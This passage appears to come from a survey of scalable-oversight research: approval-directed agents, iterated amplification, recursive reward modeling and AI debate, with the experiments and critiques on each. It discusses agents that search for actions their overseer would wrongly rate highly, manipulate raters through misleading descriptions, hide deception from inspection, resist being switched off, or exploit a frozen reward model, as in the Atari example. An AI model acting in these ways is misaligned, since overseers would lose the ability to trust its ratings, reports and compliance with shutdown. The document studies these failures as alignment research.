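So Arthur drives across, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to avoid a short detour. It can tell from Hugh's ratings which action is better, but not how much worse the other one is.

Christiano suggested two remedies. Hugh could rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or his ratings could reflect how good each result would be, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and, say, 0.999 for a detour.

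| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | What Arthur does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Takes the detour |
| By how good or bad the result is | 0.99 | 0.999 | Takes the detour |

Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. The first remedy requires Hugh to understand what Arthur is thinking, and the second requires him to choose his ratings carefully. If Hugh rates the detour 0.999, Arthur will cross only if the chance of a collapse is below 0.1%. If Hugh carelessly rates it 0.98, Arthur will drive onto the bridge again, so a small error in the ratings can do more harm than making Arthur lazy. Such numbers can be as hard to supply as the weights in a reward function for highway driving.

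Hugh can reduce the danger by sometimes rating "ask the real Hugh" above every other action. Christiano recommended this for high-stakes decisions even when Arthur correctly predicts what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when its prediction is wrong.

### An action must look good to both

The quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less capable of Arthur and Hugh, because Arthur won't take a brilliant action that it fails to think of or that Hugh would fail to appreciate. A commenter on *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would then differ from a computer copy of Hugh. Christiano answered that Arthur would resemble one if it had unlimited computing power, but that designers could build a rough version right away, and that Hugh could use the agent's help when deciding what to approve.

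Even without that help, Arthur can perform better than Hugh usually does, because the Hugh he consults is hypothetical. This Hugh can spend hours on a decision that would normally get a few seconds, and he can imagine having powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Christiano also noted that one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while he relaxes.

Hugh can also rate smaller steps. He may not be able to tell whether a chess move is sound, but he might know which lines of play deserve a closer look. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, each of which Hugh would approve of after careful thought, the whole system could play far better than Hugh does. Christiano accepted that the system might then make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and considered this an advantage. But Hugh might approve of every step in a long calculation and still dislike the result,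 and by then he may be unable to see what went wrong.

Christiano also proposed overcoming this limit by having each approval-directed agent help oversee a more capable successor, an idea that developed into iterated amplification.

### Act-based agents and the instruction to stop

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners as "act-based" agents, a name he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. All three follow people's short-term preferences about what the machine does next and leave decisions about the distant future to people.

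He argued that this makes approval-directed agents tolerant of error. Even a machine with a vague understanding of people should predict that its user won't approve of being killed or manipulated, and will usually approve of being asked. A machine that starts with a somewhat wrong picture of its user should therefore ask questions and let the user correct it.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn the wrong generalization. It might predict that people approve of whatever maximizes some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so scores highest. Christiano replied that this would be an absurdly bad prediction, and that a capable predictor should avoid it. This reply is good as long as the machine considers fairly ordinary actions. But another commenter pointed out that a machine searching for the highest-scoring action may end up with a very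 strange one, for which its predictions are least reliable.

The approach has a clearer advantage when someone tells the machine to turn itself off. In the off-switch game, a machine that is sure enough of its own judgment, or believes that people err often enough, will act without letting them decide whether to switch it off. An approval-directed agent may also believe that it could serve its user better by staying on, but it shuts down if it predicts that the user would rate shutting down highest. Its opinion of the user's competence affects the decision only through what the user would think of that opinion.

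*Abstract approval-direction* allows for extreme cases in which the user would, on reflection, want the machine to carry on. It also concedes that the proposal does not explain how a machine should doubt its own reasoning and instead leaves that problem to the overseer.

### Searching for an agent nobody designed

The 2014 essay warned that one way of building AI probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. Designers might search through a huge number of possible programs, test how each behaves and keep the ones that do well, without understanding how they work inside. Christiano saw three obstacles:

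- Data about what people approve of are scarce.
- The designers can't control what happens inside the program, which may end up pursuing some goal of its own, such as maximizing the measure of approval used in the search.
- A program that earns approval in every test may behave differently elsewhere. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people don't reliably try to have as many children as possible.

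He noted that anyone who uses such a search to build a machine with a particular goal also faces the first and third obstacles. He considered this kind of search worrying but fairly unlikely.

He later added a note disowning the section's conclusions, because he now thought that powerful black-box search, or stochastic gradient descent, could probably produce approval-directed agents. Gradient descent, which developers use to train today's leading AI systems, adjusts the numbers in a neural network a little at a time to improve its results. He wrote that his main priority was either to handle this case or to understand exactly what prevented it. He did not explain in the note how to overcome the three obstacles.

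He also wrote a version that programmers could implement. The machine usually acts on its own, but occasionally it instead sends a description of its proposed action to a person, who scores it from −1 to 1 with the help of automated assistants. Training then teaches the machine to propose actions that would score well if someone reviewed them. The machine can't raise its score through an action's effects on the world, because the person reviews the description before anything has happened. But the description itself might mislead or manipulate the person. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that some safety researchers considered this a reason to reject the approach altogether.

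### Actions that only look good

Hugh will sometimes approve of a bad action because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find exactly those actions. Hugh therefore has to be more reliable when Arthur searches more thoroughly. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful but would look perfect to Hugh. If Arthur compares ten actions chosen at random, there is about a 1% chance that they include one of these harmful actions. If it compares 10,000, they will almost certainly include at least one, and Arthur will prefer it to any good action that Hugh would rate as less than perfect.

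Christiano replied that Hugh's approval could govern Arthur's thinking as well as its actions. Hugh would not approve of Arthur searching for his blind spots, so Arthur would not do so. Nor would Arthur arrive at an action that merely tricked Hugh into a high rating, because Hugh would not approve of the steps leading to it.

Critics of the essay answered that this only moves the problem down a level, since Hugh can also misjudge a step in Arthur's reasoning. Approval also cannot guide every step, because predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation. Christiano accepted that programmers would have to choose the lowest-level steps. In 2014 he thought the most important question for further research was whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could avoid pursuing goals internally. In a later discussion, he said Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the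 actions.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the whole design is a mistake. He imagined a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard. The second motivation gives him a reason to look for ways to fool her, or even his own mental model of her. Turner argued that an agent built to maximize someone's evaluations is in the same position. It doesn't need to tamper with anything, since it can search for a plan that its evaluator would wrongly rate highly. He didn't think a smarter evaluator would solve the problem. He was about 90% confident that developers would not train an evaluator that could withstand such an agent, even if the evaluator was reasonably smarter than the agent.

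Turner was criticizing agents that try to get high ratings, not all use of ratings in training. He thought rewards might give a machine good motives of its own, just as praise can make a child hardworking without making the child care only about praise. He also made an exception for approval-directed agents with a small set of possible actions, because he expected them to have few opportunities to exploit the evaluator. But if an action could be three paragraphs of English, he thought a smart agent would find seriously misleading paragraphs.

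Rohin Shah replied that the alternative carries a similar risk, because whoever instills the good motives may get them slightly wrong. A boy whose mother meant him to work hard might learn to value difficulty instead, and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A machine rewarded for making diamonds might learn to make pictures of diamonds if its trainers once mistook a picture for the real thing. Shah also thought that a flawed evaluator might still be good enough that the agent couldn't exploit its flaws. Turner answered that a machine that maximizes ratings looks for errors in the ratings, while one with slightly wrong values doesn't look for errors in its own values.

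Turner argues convincingly against building an agent that searches a vast number of actions for the one its overseer would rate highest, but his argument doesn't show which approach is safer overall. He and Shah both thought it was hard to give a machine good values directly, and they disagreed mainly about whether relying on an evaluator is much harder.

### Pride as an example of approval-direction

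In 2026, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, tried to salvage approval-direction without the research program that had developed around it. He had never believed that Christiano's methods for strengthening an overseer would work well, but he thought the original intuition might be sound.

He built on a 2018 analysis by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that tries to get high ratings from people in the future has a reason to brainwash them. If it instead judges its plans by how people would rate them now, it doesn't have that reason, because people who have not been brainwashed will give a low rating to a plan to brainwash them.

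Byrnes argued that pride works in a similar way. Someone who admires an honest friend may badly want the friend's approval but usually won't fake honesty to get it. They imagine what the friend would think of the trick, and that deters them even if the friend would never find out. He took this as evidence that general intelligence is compatible with a form of approval-direction, since people are generally intelligent and sometimes behave this way.

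The example is encouraging, but people also talk themselves into thinking that a friend would understand. A machine better at persuading itself could describe a dishonest plan so that even the imagined friend approved, and asking for today's opinion would not prevent that. People may be safer partly because they consider only a few plans at a time.

Byrnes discussed two further difficulties. A machine makes too many decisions for a person to review, so it needs a learned substitute for its overseer, which may judge differently from the real person. If the machine is inventing a new technology, the overseer may have no idea what its proposals mean. He did not know whether the human example could help with either problem, or whether it led to a safe design.

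### Whose approval, and under what conditions

Christiano worried that if Hugh reflected for years, or found himself inside a thought experiment, he might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore suggested asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. That answer is easier to predict, and the process is less likely to change Hugh. However, a few hours may be enough to judge a letter but not a city plan, so the precaution also limits what Arthur can do well. To address this, Christiano proposed extending the overseer's powers gradually, with help from AI at each stage.

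The conditions under which Hugh rates an action matter even for small decisions. If Hugh tends to plan early nights and then stay up, Arthur may start another video or lock the screen, depending on whether it predicts the rating he would give at bedtime or the day before. Even if Arthur can predict both ratings perfectly, someone still has to decide which one counts, and that decision is a normative assumption.

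*Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that saying what a person would conclude without mistakes is a tricky philosophical problem, and argues that every approach has to solve or avoid it. Christiano preferred to avoid it by having people actually reflect, perhaps for a week at a time and with AI assistance, and training machines on the results. The designers then choose a procedure and don't have to say which of Hugh's thoughts are errors. Choosing a procedure is easier than writing a theory of human irrationality, and the choice is easier to inspect because people can see who the overseer was and how long they had to think, and can object to either.

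People may disagree about who the overseer should be. Christiano suggested that users might delegate the job to people they trusted, such as engineers at Google, as they already do today. An engineer may be a better judge than Hugh of whether a program is secure, but a worse judge of whether Hugh should sell his house. Other people's interests count only as far as the overseer cares about them. If Hugh's agent, Arthur, drafts a misleading advertisement for Hugh's shop and Hugh would approve of it after long thought, Arthur will publish it even if Hugh's customers would object.

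## Building a stronger overseer by iterated amplification

An approval-directed agent won't take a good action that its overseer would fail to appreciate, so the overseer's judgment limits how well the agent can act. One person's judgment is good enough for sorting mail, but it may not be for choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. Planners could learn from earlier systems, but it takes about ten years to see how each one turns out. They could instead train a machine to raise something they can measure now, such as riders' reported satisfaction, but the machine might learn to manipulate riders into giving high ratings.

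*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed strengthening the overseer by providing AI assistants. Its method, iterated amplification, uses a person and several copies of a model to train a better version of that model.

### One person and several copies of a model

The person starts with a question too hard to answer well alone, such as which transit design is better. They split it into easier ones: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the model answers each subquestion. The person then weighs these answers to answer the original question. Christiano and his co-authors call this arrangement $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, where $H$ is the person and $X$ is the model.

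Next, researchers train $X$ to give the same verdict directly, without the person or the subquestions, a step often called distillation. The person then works with copies of the improved model, which makes the arrangement better too, and the cycle repeats.

At the start, $X$ answers at random, so the person effectively works alone. $X$ first learns to copy the person's answers to easy questions. The person can then use $X$'s answers to handle slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to copy the new answers as well. By the end, $X$ might also help choose the subquestions and weigh the answers, leaving the person with little to do.

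Because a person can't work through every training question by hand, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. This model and $X$ produce most of the training data. The person still has to supply new examples throughout training, because they will respond differently as the answers from $X$ improve.

The method resembles AlphaZero, which trains its neural network to suggest the better moves that its search finds. AlphaZero can also learn from who won each game, but amplification has no such outside score, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person divides questions and combines answers.

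### 121 consultations

Take a person who always asks three subquestions, and a model that copies perfectly. After one round of training, the model answers as well as one unaided person. After two rounds, its answer is as good as that of a person who has consulted three others, which makes four consultations in all. After five rounds, its answer represents a question with four levels of subquestions beneath it:

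$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.$$

In every round, the person asks only three subquestions, and the model answers them using its earlier training, so nobody has to carry out 121 consultations to get this answer. Ten rounds would represent 29,524 consultations.

Mistakes can grow in the same way. If each consultation is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that all 121 are right is

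$$0.99^{121} \approx 0.30.$$

| Rounds of training | Levels of subquestions | Consultations represented | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 121 | 30% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all 121 right, each consultation could go wrong only about once in 1,150 times.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some respects. Many errors are harmless, since a slightly wrong estimate of bus delays may not change which design wins. People can also check one another's work. If three people answer each yes-or-no question and the majority decides, the error rate per question falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of getting all 121 right rises to 96%.

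But a majority vote helps this much only if people make different mistakes. If all three underestimate how long it takes to build a railway, they will agree on the wrong answer. Repetition removes random noise but not systematic bias. The same distinction made it hard to infer values from behavior. In practice the model will also copy people imperfectly, which adds errors that the table leaves out.

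If the cycle could repeat forever with perfect copying, it would approach an imaginary arrangement that Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person in HCH answers a question with help from other people, each of whom can consult more people in the same way, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching this limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Researchers use HCH to ask whether the plan would work if nothing went wrong in training.

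Hubinger answered that it depends heavily on who the people are and how they go about answering. He also thought HCH might be unable to solve some problems, such as any that require a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

### What takes the place of an error model

Christiano and his co-authors present amplification as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning that can start without a model of human mistakes. The model is trained to match the person's answer even when it is mistaken, and the designers hope that the person will make fewer mistakes as the help they receive improves. The person applies their own values when combining the answers, for example when deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for a cheaper transit system. The model learns these value judgments along with everything else.

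The plan needs hard judgments to be decomposable, instead of needing an error model. A judgment is decomposable if a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement because the collaboration only has to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. They also point out that organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which the copies don't have to manage. A weakness of this comparison is that employees share years of experience, while a copy answering one subquestion may know little about why it was asked.

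The plan also needs errors not to accumulate, or at least for people and models to catch them faster than they spread.

Even if both assumptions hold, someone still has to choose whose judgment to amplify and at what time of day to consult that person. If Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's earlier essay, would rather watch another video than sleep at bedtime, he will still prefer the video when he has a hundred assistants, unless one of them tells him something that changes his mind.

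### Yudkowsky's objections

In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism of Christiano's plan, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky said he didn't see how the plan could make a system more capable while keeping it aligned with what people want. He argued that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. For example, if many decent people each carry out a few steps of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands what the program does, their decency doesn't affect the result.

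Christiano agreed that the general claim is false and said he wasn't relying on it. In his view, a system becomes dangerous because something in it is searching for results that people would not want. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing a harmful search, and repeat. He accepted that "we're back to square one" if the combination did start such a search.

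Yudkowsky also doubted that small pieces of thinking could add up to a deep understanding. He imagined workers who each live for one day, starting out with arithmetic and bright enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how a long chain of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He thought they could do it only by running a larger program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not govern what it did.

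Christiano expected that such work could be divided up. He thought they disagreed about the "decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle the disagreement by finding and testing simple tasks on which they expected different results.

Yudkowsky also described a neural network that plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer, but only up to a limit. Someone could train a second network to reproduce the first one's longer runs, then run that for longer, and so on. Repeating this would not get past the limit, because the networks get no outside information about which moves are better. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face. This substantial assumption is hardest to check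 on moral and political questions, where people who have thought for decades still disagree.

### When the copy is not exact

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea of copying people. A machine that maximizes approval may find ways to trick the people who approve, but a perfect copy of a trustworthy person is exactly as trustworthy as the person. He worried about imperfect copies. In his example, it's easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test whether it does only that and doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. Similarly, a copy that seems human to a human judge could have any fault that the judge can't detect.

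Christiano replied that he had never expected perfect copies. He hoped to detect hidden faults by having a smarter overseer inspect the model, with some access to how it reached its answers. He also hoped to find out when a model was especially likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

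Hubinger later described a version of this inspection in which a person, assisted by the current model, examines that model for deception or other catastrophic behavior each time the training target changes. The overseer is then at least as strong as any target the model has learned to copy. But the model might still end up stronger than its targets, and even a model weaker than the overseer could escape detection if deception is easier to hide than to find.

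Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to imitate people faithfully, even people of below-average intelligence thinking for a single day, would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous. After the language model GPT-3 appeared, Christiano argued that progress in language modeling had made this view look much less plausible than it had in 2018. He thought models would probably do useful work and broadly agree with people about what one ought to do, well before they became dangerous. A critic replied that agreeing with people in simple cases had never been the hard part. The critic still doubted that a group of harmless reasoners could solve very difficult problems without the group becoming dangerous, but saw little evidence either way.

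Christiano was right that useful imitation came early. That weakens the argument that nobody could start on the plan safely. It does much less to resolve the question of hidden faults, because a model can imitate people well in every conversation anyone checks and still behave differently elsewhere.

Yudkowsky also thought some ways of guarding against bad copies would make training a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach, because less careful developers would get ahead.

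### Five puzzles without a human

Experiments in the 2018 paper showed that the training loop can work when the decomposition is known to be good. Christiano and his co-authors chose five puzzles with clear answers, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and wrote a short program to take the person's place.

In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 positions to another position, and the model has to predict where a counter will be after many moves. To find the counter's position after 40 moves, the program queries the model for its position after 20 moves, then for where a counter starting from there will be after 20 more. The model can answer both queries if it has already learned to handle 20 moves. It learns that from questions about 10 moves, and so on down to a single move, which the program can look up.

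The models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, far less than the tenfold slowdown Christiano feared.

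In the counter puzzle, the program and model together were slightly less accurate at each level than the model alone was one level down, because a correct answer required several correct subanswers. These errors could have accumulated, but the losses were small enough for learning to continue. For some puzzles, the program also caught mistakes. When looking for the shortest path, it checked that the model's proposed first step was next to the starting point. If two steps passed, it queried each one's distance from the goal and kept the closer one.

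A transit planner has few checks this reliable. Christiano and colleagues said their experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce.

### Judging a film review in pieces

Ought, a research organization, studied decomposition using people instead of machine learning. In 2019 it moved from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work. Ought (2020) reported an experiment on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews.

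An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If they rejected any step, the whole argument failed.

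Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only a claim did no better than chance. Judges who also saw subclaims and quotations accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an overall accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 65% with quotations but no subclaims, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the difference was significant.

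These figures are flattering because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of rule greatly affected accuracy. It was 59% and 55% under two other rules that Ought reported.

The judges accepted so few true claims partly because every step had to pass. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, they will accept a sound four-step argument only 41% of the time. A more lenient rule would let through more true claims but also more false ones.

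Ought also examined nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight cases, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One expert used quotations that called a film's characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats" to defend the false claim that the film was about high-school activists. Someone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, because one character was a college graduate, among other clues. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert couldn't fit them into one short quotation.

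The experiment was small and tested only shallow arguments, and Ought suggested remedies it had not yet tried, including larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words. Still, the result gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry, because the evidence that the claim was false was in the review, but no one judging a step could see enough of it.

### Summarizing a novel without reading it

OpenAI tried a longer task with real people and a large language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of these summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Books with hundreds of thousands of words needed three levels of summaries below the final one.

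The team trained the model on example summaries written by people and on people's comparisons of pairs of the model's attempts. A person judging a high-level summary could work from the summaries below it instead of reading the book. Without the decomposition, each comparison or example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The summaries were sensible, but they matched human quality for only about 5% of books. The model often left out important details or missed the broader context. The fully trained model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covered his health care law and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but not his childhood or his marriage, which the best human summary included. A version trained only on examples introduced a woman named Laura who had cancer, without saying who she was.

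Some of these failures may come from the decomposition. When the model summarized a passage, it could see summaries of what came before but not what came after. If a detective novel mentions a missing glove in chapter two, nothing so far shows that the glove matters, so the summary may leave it out, and by the last chapter the person judging the summary can't know that it mattered. Since the program cut up every book by a fixed rule, the experiment also didn't test whether a person or a model can find good subquestions.

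Errors passed from lower-level summaries to higher ones. When the team trained the model further on the lowest level, people generally rated its next-level summaries higher too. But the tree also made errors easier to find, because someone who doubted a fact in the final summary could trace it down to the original passage. A model trained by distillation to answer directly needs less computation, but its answers are harder to check because it produces no intermediate steps to trace.

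### Recursive reward modeling

In one variant of amplification, assistants help people judge a machine's work instead of producing answers for the machine to copy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues called this recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A person first trains a simple agent $A_1$ by giving feedback on its results, much as in RLHF. $A_1$ then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent $A_2$, which helps evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

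One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would take days to read each draft, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train assistants for them separately.

The approach relies on evaluation being easier than doing the work, which is often true. For example, it can take a very long time to find a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. Leike and his co-authors acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, for which judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

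"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes its method, recursive reward modeling, as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. Reward modeling lets the agent find solutions that nobody could have demonstrated, but it gives up some of what attracted Yudkowsky to copying people. An agent that searches for high rewards will also find the mistakes in a reward model. In one Atari experiment, researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Continuing to collect human feedback during training can correct such mistakes as the agent finds them.

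Learning rewards from people's comparisons also reintroduces a model of human error, usually Boltzmann noise. Amplification therefore comes closest to avoiding such a model when it trains by imitation, but Christiano and his co-authors expected many important applications to use learned rewards instead.

The person must also divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the author agent may write any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what is missing. They left open whether a small mistake by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could reduce such mistakes. If the mistakes stay within bounds, one could argue step by step, as in a proof by induction, that the whole series is safe, but the argument would fail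 at the first agent whose assistants missed something serious.

### AI help and written principles

OpenAI's book project grew directly out of both proposals, as Wu and colleagues say, and Leike and Christiano managed the team. The project's summarizer is also an example of what laboratories call AI-assisted evaluation, in which a model's output helps a person judge work they could not easily judge alone.

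Developers can also ask a model to judge outputs against a list of written principles, then train another model on its verdicts. Like amplification, this AI feedback is meant to produce more judgments than people could make unaided, but the resemblance is weaker because people contribute mainly by writing the principles in advance. Nobody has to split up a particular question or weigh the answers, so if the judging model misreads a principle, training will reinforce the misreading unless someone checks the verdicts.

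A model that lists the flaws in an answer before a person rates it is closer to the original idea, especially if developers use the person's ratings to train the next assistant. The person still makes the decision and can reject a criticism that seems wrong. But they may miss a flaw that the assistant doesn't mention, just as Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence.

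## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Debate adds a second AI system that wins by pointing out flaws a single AI assistant would leave out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as another way to train AI on questions too hard for a person to judge alone.

### How the game works

The game has four steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
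2. Each of them gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters play many games during training and learn the strategies that win. Nobody tells either of them to lie, and both may give the same answer. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

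Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. They never discuss beaches or prices, but if both are good at predicting which arguments would win, the arguments they chose are evidence about the ones they left out.

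Debate can also expose a single false step in a long argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Without help, the judge would have to test every number to check this. Instead, Alice has to say how many primes there are in each half of the range. She says 15 up to 50, which is correct, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits that range in half too, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. After seven splits, she is defending the claim that 99 is prime. Bob wins because the judge can easily check that 99 is divisible by 3.

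With a million numbers, this would take only 20 splits. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start, because then Bob has no error to point out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debaters could narrow a disagreement about software in the same way. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

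### What an ideal judge could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, to estimate how much debate could widen the range of problems a judge can decide. They modeled the human judge as an algorithm $H$ that can do only fairly short computations, so by itself it can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI system proposes solutions for $H$ to check, the two can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify.

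With two debaters, Alice has a winning strategy if she can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge sides with her:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots \exists x_{n-1} :\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1.$$

Here $q$ is the question and the $x$'s are the debaters' statements. If the number of statements can grow moderately with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

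The judge in this result never makes a mistake in a short computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Later theory suggests that debate would not take much of a judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how few bits of a debate a judge needs to inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that very few can be enough. In the prime-counting debate, the judge only has to add a few pairs of numbers and test whether one number is prime.

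### Arguing over six pixels

AI systems in 2018 could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. An honest debater argued for the correct digit, and a liar argued for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. Both saw the whole picture and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a neural network that saw only those few pixels. The researchers counted a win for the honest debater only if it could beat all nine possible lies.

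| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, debate raised accuracy to only 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. This supports making debaters state their claims early, so that they can't change them later.

The experiment shows that an adversary can help a judge who sees very little. But the debaters could not reveal a false pixel, and nobody had to follow an argument. Some lies also worked much more often than others. The judge was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8, partly because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show the blank space that an 8 would have filled.

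### The claim about human error

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The judge may know little and start with the wrong answer, but must recognize a good refutation more reliably than they could find the truth alone. Debate therefore requires that an opponent be able to correct people's mistakes, but it doesn't require a list of human biases.

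That claim may fail if people judge an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's best refutation may use premises that the judge rejects. The claim also has little bearing on questions where neither debater needs to lie. One debater could argue truthfully for watching another video and the other for going to bed, and the judge would still have to weigh enjoyment tonight against tiredness tomorrow.

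Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments on people could settle whether human judges are good enough. They thought debate could amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider might become less biased, while one who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice might reward debaters for feeding it. They suspected that debate improves judgments above some threshold of ability and worsens them below it, but nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on.

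Researchers could test whether honest debaters would win without waiting for better AI, by having people play the debaters. The dishonest debaters had to be skilled, because even if honest debaters beat inexperienced liars, a machine trained on millions of games might still find a dishonest strategy that wins.

Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, a layperson who was present throughout chose the liar, because they had misunderstood the question and the honest expert didn't realize it. In the second, they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

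### Experiments with human judges

Many early experiments asked judges about a story that only the debaters could read in full. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models improved the accuracy of weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved it further. But that same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence that the judge lacked.

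More recent experiments test whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. About half the judges began with a correct belief about the general subject and half with a false one.

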